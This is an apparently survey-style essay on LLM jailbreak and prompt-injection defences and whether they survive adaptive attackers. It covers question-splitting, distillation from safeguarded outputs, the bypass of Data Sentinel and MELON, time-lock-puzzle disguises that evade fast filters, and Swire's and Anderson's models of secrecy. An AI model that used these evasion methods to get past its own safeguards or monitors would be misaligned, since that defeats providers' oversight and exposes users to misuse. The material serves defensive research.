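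GPT-5 improved more over o3, scoring 9 percentage points higher on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Its mistakes were also less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement. The tests also used ordinary users' prompts and graded one answer at a time, so they provide little evidence about determined attackers.

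### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI still uses the same threshold for harm, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) grades answers to jailbreaks on whether they "meaningfully facilitate harm". The card's results on difficult prompts don't improve steadily from model to model. On prompts about violent crime, 95.5% of GPT-5.1's answers complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 97.5% for GPT-5.2 and 93.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't represent ordinary use, because OpenAI chose prompts that earlier models had handled badly and tested the models without their external safeguards.

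In cybersecurity, OpenAI seems to be relying more on blocking again. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it lets users retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had trained the model to "more reliably refuse harmful cyber requests". *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more useful by steering them towards explanations and constructive alternatives, while keeping the boundary between answering and refusing.

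A general answer does little for a scientist who needs the details for legitimate work. One solution is to check who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that the company offers only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

### Combining harmless answers

The main objection to judging answers one at a time is that an attacker can combine several harmless ones. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks in which one language model splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, asks a stronger model each part, and works out the answer from the replies. These attacks aren't jailbreaks, because the stronger model never has to produce anything forbidden.

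They measured the harm by how much the attacker learned. If the attacking model gives the correct answer a probability of $p_0$ before the exchange and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

A rise from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98 (using natural logarithms), while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer. On biology questions, splitting leaked 0.95 on average with one attacking model and 0.59 with another, while the PAIR jailbreak leaked 0.43 and 0.28. Splitting also triggered the safety filters less often.

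Glukhov and colleagues then asked what it would cost to guarantee a limit on leakage. In their simplest scheme, the system gives its real answer with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{max}},\,1\right)$$

and otherwise returns nothing. Here $\varepsilon$ is the leakage allowed per question and $L_{max}$ is the most that any one answer could reveal. If $L_{max}$ is 1 and the limit is 0.1, the system answers 10% of the time. Honest users who ask the same questions also lose 90% of the benefit. To keep the same total limit over ten questions, the system might have to answer only 1% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any scheme with such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn. Safe completions avoid most of this cost, but they offer no such guarantee.

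In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that doesn't. The task was to write a program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program and Llama 2 70B added the flaw. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 43% of the combined attempts successful, compared with at most about 3% for either model alone. This approach suits tasks in which only the easy part is harmful. Leaving out the usable steps should protect better when those steps are the difficult part.

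### Measurements on newer models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested splitting on 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the best result from four jailbreaks in the third column.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Question split into parts |
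|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

The GPT-5 result is the most relevant because OpenAI had trained that model with safe completions. It resisted jailbreaks better than the other models, but splitting the question still worked about half the time. The gain from splitting is smaller than it looks, because refusals count as wrong answers while someone who guessed would get some questions right. Brown and colleagues also treated an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it, without expert review.

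A filter that sees one question at a time has trouble detecting this attack. The researchers measured how often a classifier ranked a harmful example above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. A standard safety classifier scored 60% on the split questions and 71% on jailbreaks. Keeping each user's most suspicious questions and judging them together raised a larger model's score from 71% to 86%, but attackers could weaken this defence by mixing in many harmless questions. OpenAI says it also looks for unsafe patterns across conversations with GPT-5.6.

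An attacker can also use harmless answers as training data. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. This is a form of distillation. They measured the share of the gap in ability that the training closed:

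$$\frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)},$$

where $m$ is the test score, $W$ the open-weight model before training, $F$ the same model afterwards, and $S$ a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Llama 3.3 70B, the training closed 39% of the gap. Training on chemistry textbooks achieved little or nothing. When the answers came from the newer Claude 4 Opus, the figure rose to 71%.

In a separate comparison, training on harmful chemistry answers closed 51% of the gap and training on harmless ones closed 34%, so withholding the harmful answers still removed about a third of the benefit. Kaunismaa and colleagues say that to remove the rest, providers would have to block subjects as ordinary as the chemistry of making soap.

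### How useful jailbroken answers are

Leaving out details matters less if jailbroken answers are already too poor to use, but their quality is hard to measure. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in chemistry answers and tested two ways of marking them. The marking scheme from the first Constitutional Classifiers study, which counts technical terms, caught 10.5% of the mistakes. Their own method, in which a model compares each part of an answer with reference answers, caught 50.9%. A jailbroken answer can therefore score well despite mistakes that would make it fail in practice.

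The "jailbreak tax" is the loss of ability that a jailbreak causes in a model. According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kristina Nikolić and colleagues found that this loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, with some of the largest losses from PAIR and TAP. The high success rates of those two attacks may therefore overstate how much they help an attacker.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much accuracy newer Claude models lose under jailbreaks. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless questions from five science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result. The table compares normal accuracy with average accuracy under the jailbreaks for the weakest model and for the strongest, run at maximum thinking effort.

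| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

On average, Haiku lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus lost 7.7%. Two-thirds of the points Opus lost came from CloningScenarios, which involves long laboratory procedures. Weaker models lost more, partly because they couldn't decode the ciphers.

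The loss also varied by attack. Stronger models lost little under role-play and similar jailbreaks, but most of these jailbreaks failed against Anthropic's current classifiers. Some complicated ciphers got past the classifiers more than half the time, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking reliably got past them with a loss of less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make it less capable.

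That conclusion is sound for question answering, but the jailbreak tax may be higher for longer tasks. In a preliminary test on biology research tasks, where Opus 4.6 used tools and delegated work to copies of itself, nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. Because the main experiment used harmless questions, it also can't show whether a jailbroken model would still leave out dangerous details, as safe-completion training is meant to ensure.

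### Omission under a public rule

Leaving out the usable steps can work as a defence even when everyone knows the rule. OpenAI has published its reward formula, its threshold for harm and examples of what its models may say. An attacker who reads them learns that an answer about car theft should stay general, but still doesn't have the missing details. Glukhov and colleagues also assume, in their formal definition of jailbreaks, that attacker and developer both know which answers are forbidden. Hiding a classifier's score, by contrast, stops helping once the attacker can infer it.

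A public rule can still help attackers a little. Someone who knows that the model refuses requests that state a harmful aim will avoid stating one. The model also still has the knowledge it leaves out of its answers, so a jailbreak may recover it.

Researchers who publish attacks make a similar distinction between the method and the usable detail. Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that keeping their findings secret would be "security through obscurity" and wouldn't stop attackers from discovering the same weakness. They published the method but left out the exact tasks, the marking schemes and some of the example prompts.

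## Whether defences survive attackers who know how they work

Leaving dangerous steps out of a model's answers can work as a defence even when attackers know the model does this. Many other defences look strong mainly because their developers tested them against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. Tests with adaptive attackers show how much protection remains once attackers know the design.

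### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. A change to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and attackers find such changes by following gradients. By 2018, several groups had built classifiers on which this method failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine of these defences, all of which had been designed, according to their creators, to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on making the gradients useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step with no gradient.

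The classifiers were still easy to fool, because attackers could approximate the missing gradients. Suppose a defence cleans up each image $x$ with a function $g$ before the classifier $f$ sees it. Cleaning changes the image only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can calculate the gradient as if $g$ did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

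An attacker facing a randomised defence can average the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used methods like this to break seven of the nine defences, six completely and one partly. The six classified at most 9% of the attacked images correctly. The other two defences trained the classifier on attacks generated during training, and the better of them still classified 47% correctly.

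The designers had published their methods, so a leaked secret didn't cause these defences to fail. They had tested the defences with an attack that needed gradients, and took the attack's failure as a sign of security. The same mistake is possible with a language model that returns no token probabilities. A search for jailbreaks may fail because the model is robust, or only because the search has no probabilities to guide it.

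### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a similar study of language models. They chose twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, to stop jailbreaks.

For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four kinds:

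- Gradient attacks used GCG, and only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for progress. This model also received the method section of the paper that described the defence.
- Automated search had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries per test case.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

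Attacks found with reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on examples of attacks. They also succeeded in every test of StruQ, another defence based on training. The search raised the attack success rate against a similar defence, MetaSecAlign, from 2% to 96%.

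The table shows seven further defences, which the researchers tested on an assistant that uses tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
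| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Small classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Small classifier | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Google's own filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

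PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it cut the share of normal tasks the assistant completed from 74% without a defence to 39%.

The human participants did even better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual's success rate was 75%. Nobody had told the participants that a defence might be present, so hiding it did not stop them. However, they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it worked, which is more than many commercial systems show.

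Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues had bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with attack success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

### Data Sentinel and MELON

Two of the twelve defences depend on information that the attacker is supposed not to have, so they bear most directly on secrecy.

Data Sentinel protects a model that processes text from strangers, for example by judging whether a review is positive or negative. An attacker might plant an instruction in the review that makes the model do a different task. Data Sentinel first gives the text to a second model, along with a secret key and an instruction to repeat the key and ignore everything else. If the second model doesn't repeat the key, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text instead, and Data Sentinel rejects the text. The defence's developers tested it against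 attacks that they considered adaptive and reported that it missed almost none.

Nasr and colleagues trained an attack that at first produced crude instructions, which failed. It then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. The successful texts redefined the assigned task without openly replacing it, so the second model still repeated the key while the main model did what the attacker wanted. The attack got past the defence in every case.

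This differs from breaking a cipher, where the attacker has to find the key or exploit a flaw in the method that makes the key unnecessary. Data Sentinel has such a flaw, because the finished attack works whatever the key is. But the attack was developed using a training score that included how readily the second model repeated the key, which an outsider could not normally see.

MELON assumes that an assistant's actions should depend on what the user asked. It runs the assistant normally and records its actions, then repeats the run with the user's request replaced by a dummy request that asks only for a summary of what the tools returned. If the assistant takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from planted text.

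Even without information about the second run, the search succeeded 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, because it happened to find instructions that took effect only in the first run. When the researchers gave the search full details of MELON's paper and code, it quickly produced instructions that depended on which task the assistant was doing, and success rose to 95%.

Without any defence, the search always succeeded on this model. MELON therefore stopped about a quarter of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it and about a twentieth when the attacker did. Most of this modest protection came from secrecy.

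### Budgets and feedback

Nasr and colleagues reported results with and without knowledge of the design only for MELON. In the other cases, the new attacks had larger budgets, more feedback and better search methods than the original tests, as well as more knowledge of the defence. The loss of secrecy therefore can't explain the whole rise in attack success from near zero to 90%.

The researchers gave attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much computing power it would take to break. They cite Kerckhoffs for the assumption that the attacker knows the system. Some attacks still needed few queries. Against the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches typically took between 14 and 46, which is too few for a provider to rely on noticing the attempts.

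The feedback available to the attacker may have mattered more. The search against the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score as well as its verdict, and a developer could withhold the score. Davies and colleagues later showed with Boundary Point Jailbreaking that an attacker can sometimes succeed with the verdict alone, but needs hundreds of thousands of queries.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Undefended GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with almost any of the defences. The researchers think a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

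### Defences that kept some of their effect

A defence can still work when attackers adapt to it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an experiment that continued the search for jailbreaks against each of seven safeguards. Without a safeguard, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model, which is a separate safety classifier, reduced this to 3%. Another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference.

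*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its original attack process against the finished version of its guard for AI agents. The attack success rate fell from 43% to 8% for attacks on private data, but only from 53% to 43% for the hardest category. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which analyses a public contest to trick an email assistant, reports that detectors blocked many attacks that would otherwise have worked.

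These results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues, who call detectors useful but limited. An attack that does badly against a defence may be a weak attack. The JBShield paper, which describes a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's activations, reported that no GCG-based attack succeeded. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) also found that standard GCG failed, but that GCG evaded detection once its objective was changed to also lower the two scores the detector uses. Building that attack required knowing the detector's design and being able to read the activations.

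### The same defence with its design known and unknown

Few experiments vary only what the attacker knows. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), for example, leaves testing against attackers who know the defence to future work.

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, come closest. They work at Uber, where they built a filter that compares each message with a list of the things an assistant is meant to do. They had several language models attack it, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, with three levels of knowledge:

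| What the attacker knew | Share of attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| The general architecture | Over 90% |
| The exact model and the structure of its prompt | Over 90% |
| The full wording of the list | Over 85% |

Once attackers knew the filter existed, knowing the exact model gave them no further advantage. The list helped them most, but the filter still blocked most attacks by the strongest attacker. Pal and colleagues think the list is unlikely to leak. This is plausible because the filter returns only a decision to allow or block, so an attacker can't get it to write out the list. Two things weaken this evidence. Uber was testing its own product, and the attacking models' safety training limited their attacks.

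Knowing small facts can also help attackers. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), attacks that correctly named the user and the model succeeded 4.1% more often, while wrong guesses made attacks slightly less effective.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which compared attackers who could read the target's reasoning with attackers who couldn't. The jailbreak studies of reasoning traces didn't make this comparison. In each of 100 test scenarios, 16 copies of a model worked together to plant instructions that would make the target take a harmless action the user hadn't asked for. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted the first 150 attempts.

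| Target | Reasoning visible | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning hidden, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92% | 100% | 87% |

The attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash in the first two columns of results and Gemini 4 Argon in the last. Hiding the reasoning helped all four targets, although differences of two scenarios in 100 could easily be due to chance. Using the stronger attacker more than cancelled the benefit for every target. With up to 320 attempts, this attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of the scenarios without seeing any reasoning.

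Kurakin and colleagues also varied what the attackers knew at the start. Giving them tactics that had worked on an older Gemini model reduced the resistance of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 91% to 73% against the weaker attacker, but only from 35% to 34% against the stronger one. The stronger attacker could apparently find effective tactics without being given them. If this also holds for jailbreaks, secrecy will protect less as attackers get better models.

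Another Google DeepMind study, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), compared attacks developed on an undefended model with attacks developed while the defence was running. Across 24 combinations of eight defences and three attack methods, attacks developed with the defence running did at least as well in 16 and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that in those eight the defence made the scores guiding the attack search noisy without making the model any safer, much as the image defences had hidden their gradients. The comparison measures the effect of practising on the defended system, which an attacker can do without knowing its design.

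The same study shows that testing only with old attacks can make a model seem safer than it is. A collection of planted instructions that worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist them, but new attacks developed on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. An explicit warning about private data, placed after the untrusted text, was more effective. With it, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. However, the warning interferes when a user wants to share such data.

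### The limits of filters weaker than the model

Companies want filters that need much less computing power than the models they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that no such filter can be reliable for every possible model.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has done a fixed amount of computing. In the best-known version, the solver has to calculate

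$$x^{2^t} \bmod N,$$

the remainder after dividing $x^{2^t}$ by $N$, where $N$ is the product of two large primes. The only known way for an outsider is to square $x$ a total of $t$ times, one after another, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and has a shortcut.

With $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $x = 2$ and $t = 10$, an outsider needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker can divide the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, use the remainder, 4, as the new exponent, and get $2^4 = 16$ almost at once.

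In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in ordinary-looking text. A program that generates text uses random numbers to choose among possible words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle, so the result looks like any other text from the program. The model recovers the puzzle from the text, solves it and obeys the request. A filter that has to finish much sooner than the model can't solve the puzzle, and can't tell the text from an innocent prompt.

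The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. It also concerns a model built specially to decode and obey such messages, so it doesn't show that attackers can always get past the filter on an ordinary chatbot. Ball and colleagues accept that the model is contrived, but point out that cryptographic weaknesses that once seemed artificial have later led to real thefts.

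Keeping the filter secret would make no difference here, because the attacker doesn't need to know which filter the company uses. The theorem first fixes the attacker's method and the model, and then shows that every sufficiently fast filter fails. The result depends on how much computing the filter can do.

The theorem does not cover defences that use the model's internals, such as the probe Anthropic has added to its classifiers, which reads the model's activations. A filter can also check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues prove a limit for output filters too, but it applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, which is less of a problem with plain instructions for making a weapon.

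### A test on production systems

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, tested the idea on ordinary chatbots. They disguised known jailbreaks so that a large model could read them but a small, fast filter could not, because reading them took many steps. They had no inside knowledge of any filter and inferred from refusals that filters were present.

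The disguised prompts worked on all 12 harmful requests with Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and on 11 with Mistral's Le Chat. The evidence that the disguise defeated a filter comes mainly from Gemini and DeepSeek, where the undisguised jailbreaks always failed. On Grok and Le Chat, the undisguised jailbreaks already worked on 11 of the 12 requests, counting partial successes.

Fairoze and colleagues say their attack has no formal connection to the theorem. A filter could learn to recognise any one disguise, but attackers can keep inventing others. The researchers also tested 14 openly available filters. DeepSeek-R1, a full-size reasoning model, detected the disguised prompts when used as a filter. It took an average of 3.5 seconds per prompt, while the small specialised classifiers all took less than 0.3 seconds.

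The attack worked on these four services even though the attackers didn't know how the filters worked. Knowing might have made the attack faster, but the researchers had no informed attackers for comparison. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack. They often began to write the harmful answer and then removed it, which suggests that a check on the output stopped the attack after the input filter had missed it.

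Deployed systems still differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the testers combined techniques at random or with expert guidance. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Outsiders can't fully inspect the safeguards of any of the four models, so secrecy alone can't explain why two of them did so much better.

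## When secrecy helps the defender, and what it costs outsiders

A defence that fails once attackers understand it may still be worth hiding if understanding it takes them a long time. Two models of ordinary computer security from the early 2000s help estimate when secrecy is likely to be worthwhile.

### Swire's model of repeated attacks

The American law professor Peter Swire wanted to explain why computer experts say there is no security through obscurity while armies routinely hide their defences. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an early draft of a model he published in 2004, he uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less use against someone who has already climbed out of it or been told by friends where it is.

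In Swire's model, a secret loses its value faster when attackers can try more often, learn more from each try, and share what they learn more easily. Secrecy works best when every attack is effectively the first. He imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. An attacker with one copy would probably freeze it on the first try, but an attacker with many copies can try all twelve.

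Hiding a classifier's threshold is a weak defence. In Boundary Point Jailbreaking, each query cost about a twentieth of a cent and showed whether the classifier had flagged it. Anyone with a working jailbreak can also post it online.

Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because a trespasser who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing, whereas one who falls into a pit learns where it is. A refusal is like the pit, because it shows the attacker that a particular prompt failed. A system that silently records suspicious requests and compares them later is more like the camera, so its rules should stay secret for longer.

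The camera's owner still reveals something by acting on the pictures. Swire recalls that in the First World War, British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. Before using it, they made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, so that Germany would keep using the code. Similarly, a provider that bans an account moments after a suspicious request shows the attacker what set off the ban. Waiting would reveal less but leave the attacker active in the meantime.

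The published version of the model adds the question of whether disclosure also helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the result in a grid of four cases. Swire did not write about language models, so the examples in the last column are only one way to apply the model.

| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Possible example |
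|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The general design of a safeguard that other developers could copy |
| Military | High | Low | A classifier's score for each request |
| Information sharing | High | High | A jailbreak that works on several companies' models |
| Public domain | Low | Low | A rule that anyone can discover by using the assistant |

According to the same summary, disclosure helps defenders most when many separate people have to fix their own systems and nobody can order them to. A hosted chatbot is closer to the military case, since the provider can change its safeguards for every user at once. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines are closer to the open-source case, because each has to find out about a weakness and deal with it.

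The model ranks each factor only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes. Readers can therefore use it to judge which secrets will probably stop being effective first, but not whether they will last a week or a year.

Swire posted the paper to a security mailing list and got a mixed reception. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), he said he was asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography. One critic, Barry Fitzgerald, replied that open-source advocates demand disclosure only about programs they have received a copy of. On that view, users of a hosted model have no special claim to see how it works. But Fitzgerald also thought that anyone who can keep experimenting with a locked box will eventually learn its secrets, and users can experiment with a hosted model in the same way.

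### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, being able to inspect a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose testers try inputs at random, and the developer fixes every flaw they hit without adding new ones. Let $N$ be the number of flaws left after $t$ tests, and $E$ the rate at which further tests hit a flaw. Flaws disappear as fast as testers find them, so $dN/dt=-E$. It follows that

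$$\frac{d}{dt}(N+Et)=-E+E+t\frac{dE}{dt}=t\frac{dE}{dt}<0,$$

because failures become rarer as testing goes on. The sum $N+Et$ starts at $N_0$, the original number of flaws, and can only fall, so $Et$ can never exceed $N_0$. Anderson then shows that, for a large system, $Et$ stays close to a constant $K$ over a wide range of $t$:

$$E \approx \frac{K}{t}.$$

Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

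Now suppose that secrecy makes every flaw $\lambda$ times harder to find. If only the attackers face this obstacle, their success rate falls to $K/\lambda t$. But if the testers faced it too, their $t$ tests did only as much good as $t/\lambda$ tests of an open system, and

$$E \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda}=\frac{K}{t}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ cancels out. With $\lambda=7$, a flaw that would have taken 10 minutes to find takes 70 minutes. Attackers are slower, but the testers were also slower and so left more flaws for attackers to find.

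OpenAI's change to logit bias gives a rare measured value of $\lambda$, about 15 for recovering a logit. The change slowed down both people trying to steal part of a model and outsiders who wanted to use the same measurements to check whether a provider had quietly replaced a model.

Whether withholding helps therefore depends on who does the testing. A developer's own staff can read the scores, reasoning traces and activations that attackers can't. If they find most of the flaws, secrecy slows attackers far more than testers. Anderson considered this possibility for commercial software, which employees test with the source code before outsiders test it without. He thought the outsiders' testing would soon outweigh the employees' even if $\lambda$ were 100, because there might be tens of thousands of outsiders. An AI developer may be better placed, since it can use its full access to run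 automated attacks on its own system. Nobody seems to have measured what share of flaws a developer's own testing finds.

Some of the argument's assumptions also fail for language models. Training a model to resist one jailbreak may leave similar ones working, so a flaw that testers have found isn't necessarily fixed. A new model can also introduce new flaws, which undoes some of the benefit of earlier testing.

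Anderson was mostly interested in what upsets the balance in practice. One example is a system with very many flaws that are each very hard to find. If a system has a million flaws, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average, an attacker who needs any one of them will succeed after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that flaw first. If jailbreaks are like this, attackers have the advantage whether or not the developer publishes anything.

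### What could serve as the key

Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key. In Swire's model, a key is effective because an attacker who finds one user's key learns nothing about the next user's, so each attack is again a first attack. A key for a language model's defences would have to be easy to change, hard to guess and necessary for an attack to succeed.

System prompts are easy to change but too easy to extract to make good secrets. Data Sentinel, a defence against prompt injection, used a secret key that was easy to change and hard to guess, but the attack that beat it worked with any key.

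One of Anthropic's ideas for resisting Boundary Point Jailbreaking is to choose at random between classifiers. This follows Swire's suggestion that the defender should keep moving the pits, or ship a program in "five or fifty or five million separate versions". If there are $n$ classifiers and an attack beats only one of them, the attacker needs $n$ tries on average, so the secret is worth $\log_2 n$ bits. With 16 classifiers that is 4 bits, while modern ciphers commonly use keys of 128 bits or more. An attack that beats all 16 works without the secret. Random choice could still be useful alongside monitoring, because an attack that beats one classifier in 16 would be blocked 15 times on average before getting through. But the provider would have to train and test every version, and Swire warns that varying software in this way can cause unpredictable faults.

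The providers that encrypt reasoning traces use real cryptographic keys. Nobody broke the encryption in 2026, but researchers could still get the text because the models could read it.

The closest equivalent to Kerckhoffs's key may be a login. If a company offers a model with fewer restrictions only to verified scientists, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind, everyone can know the rule and still be unable to use the model without an account. The company can cancel a stolen login and issue another. However, a login protects only abilities that the public doesn't get, so it doesn't help protect a chatbot that anyone can use. It also can't stop a verified user from misusing the model.

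### The case for secrecy

Even if a secret can't last, it can delay attackers long enough for the developer to fix a flaw. Hosted models suit this strategy unusually well because the provider can change its own servers without telling anyone. By contrast, a software company can't send a patch to millions of customers without also showing attackers what was wrong, as Swire points out.

Delay also works because most attackers are not experts. Swire's interviews with security specialists suggested that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script and didn't know what to do if a step failed. He concluded that it can make sense to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready.

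Some evidence for this comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that researchers disclosed in full with attacks on flaws they disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Jailbreaks may spread even more easily, since many are text that anyone can paste into a chat window.

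Keeping a model's weights and classifiers secret can also help the provider detect attackers. Without copies of these, attackers must practise on a substitute, which may behave differently, or on the live service, where the provider can record every attempt. Secrecy is therefore more valuable to a provider that watches for repeated probing.

All of these benefits depend on the developer using the time and the records to fix the flaw, because secrecy otherwise only delays the attack.

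### The case against secrecy

In Anderson's experience, vendors were often slow to fix flaws. He notes that IBM used to fix a fault in its mainframe software only after customers had reported it eight times. Security vendors often kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act, partly because a patch would contradict their earlier promises. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Anderson thought vendors might do little without the threat of eventual disclosure.

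Swire reached a similar conclusion from economics. He expected companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and government agencies to do the same because they face no competition.

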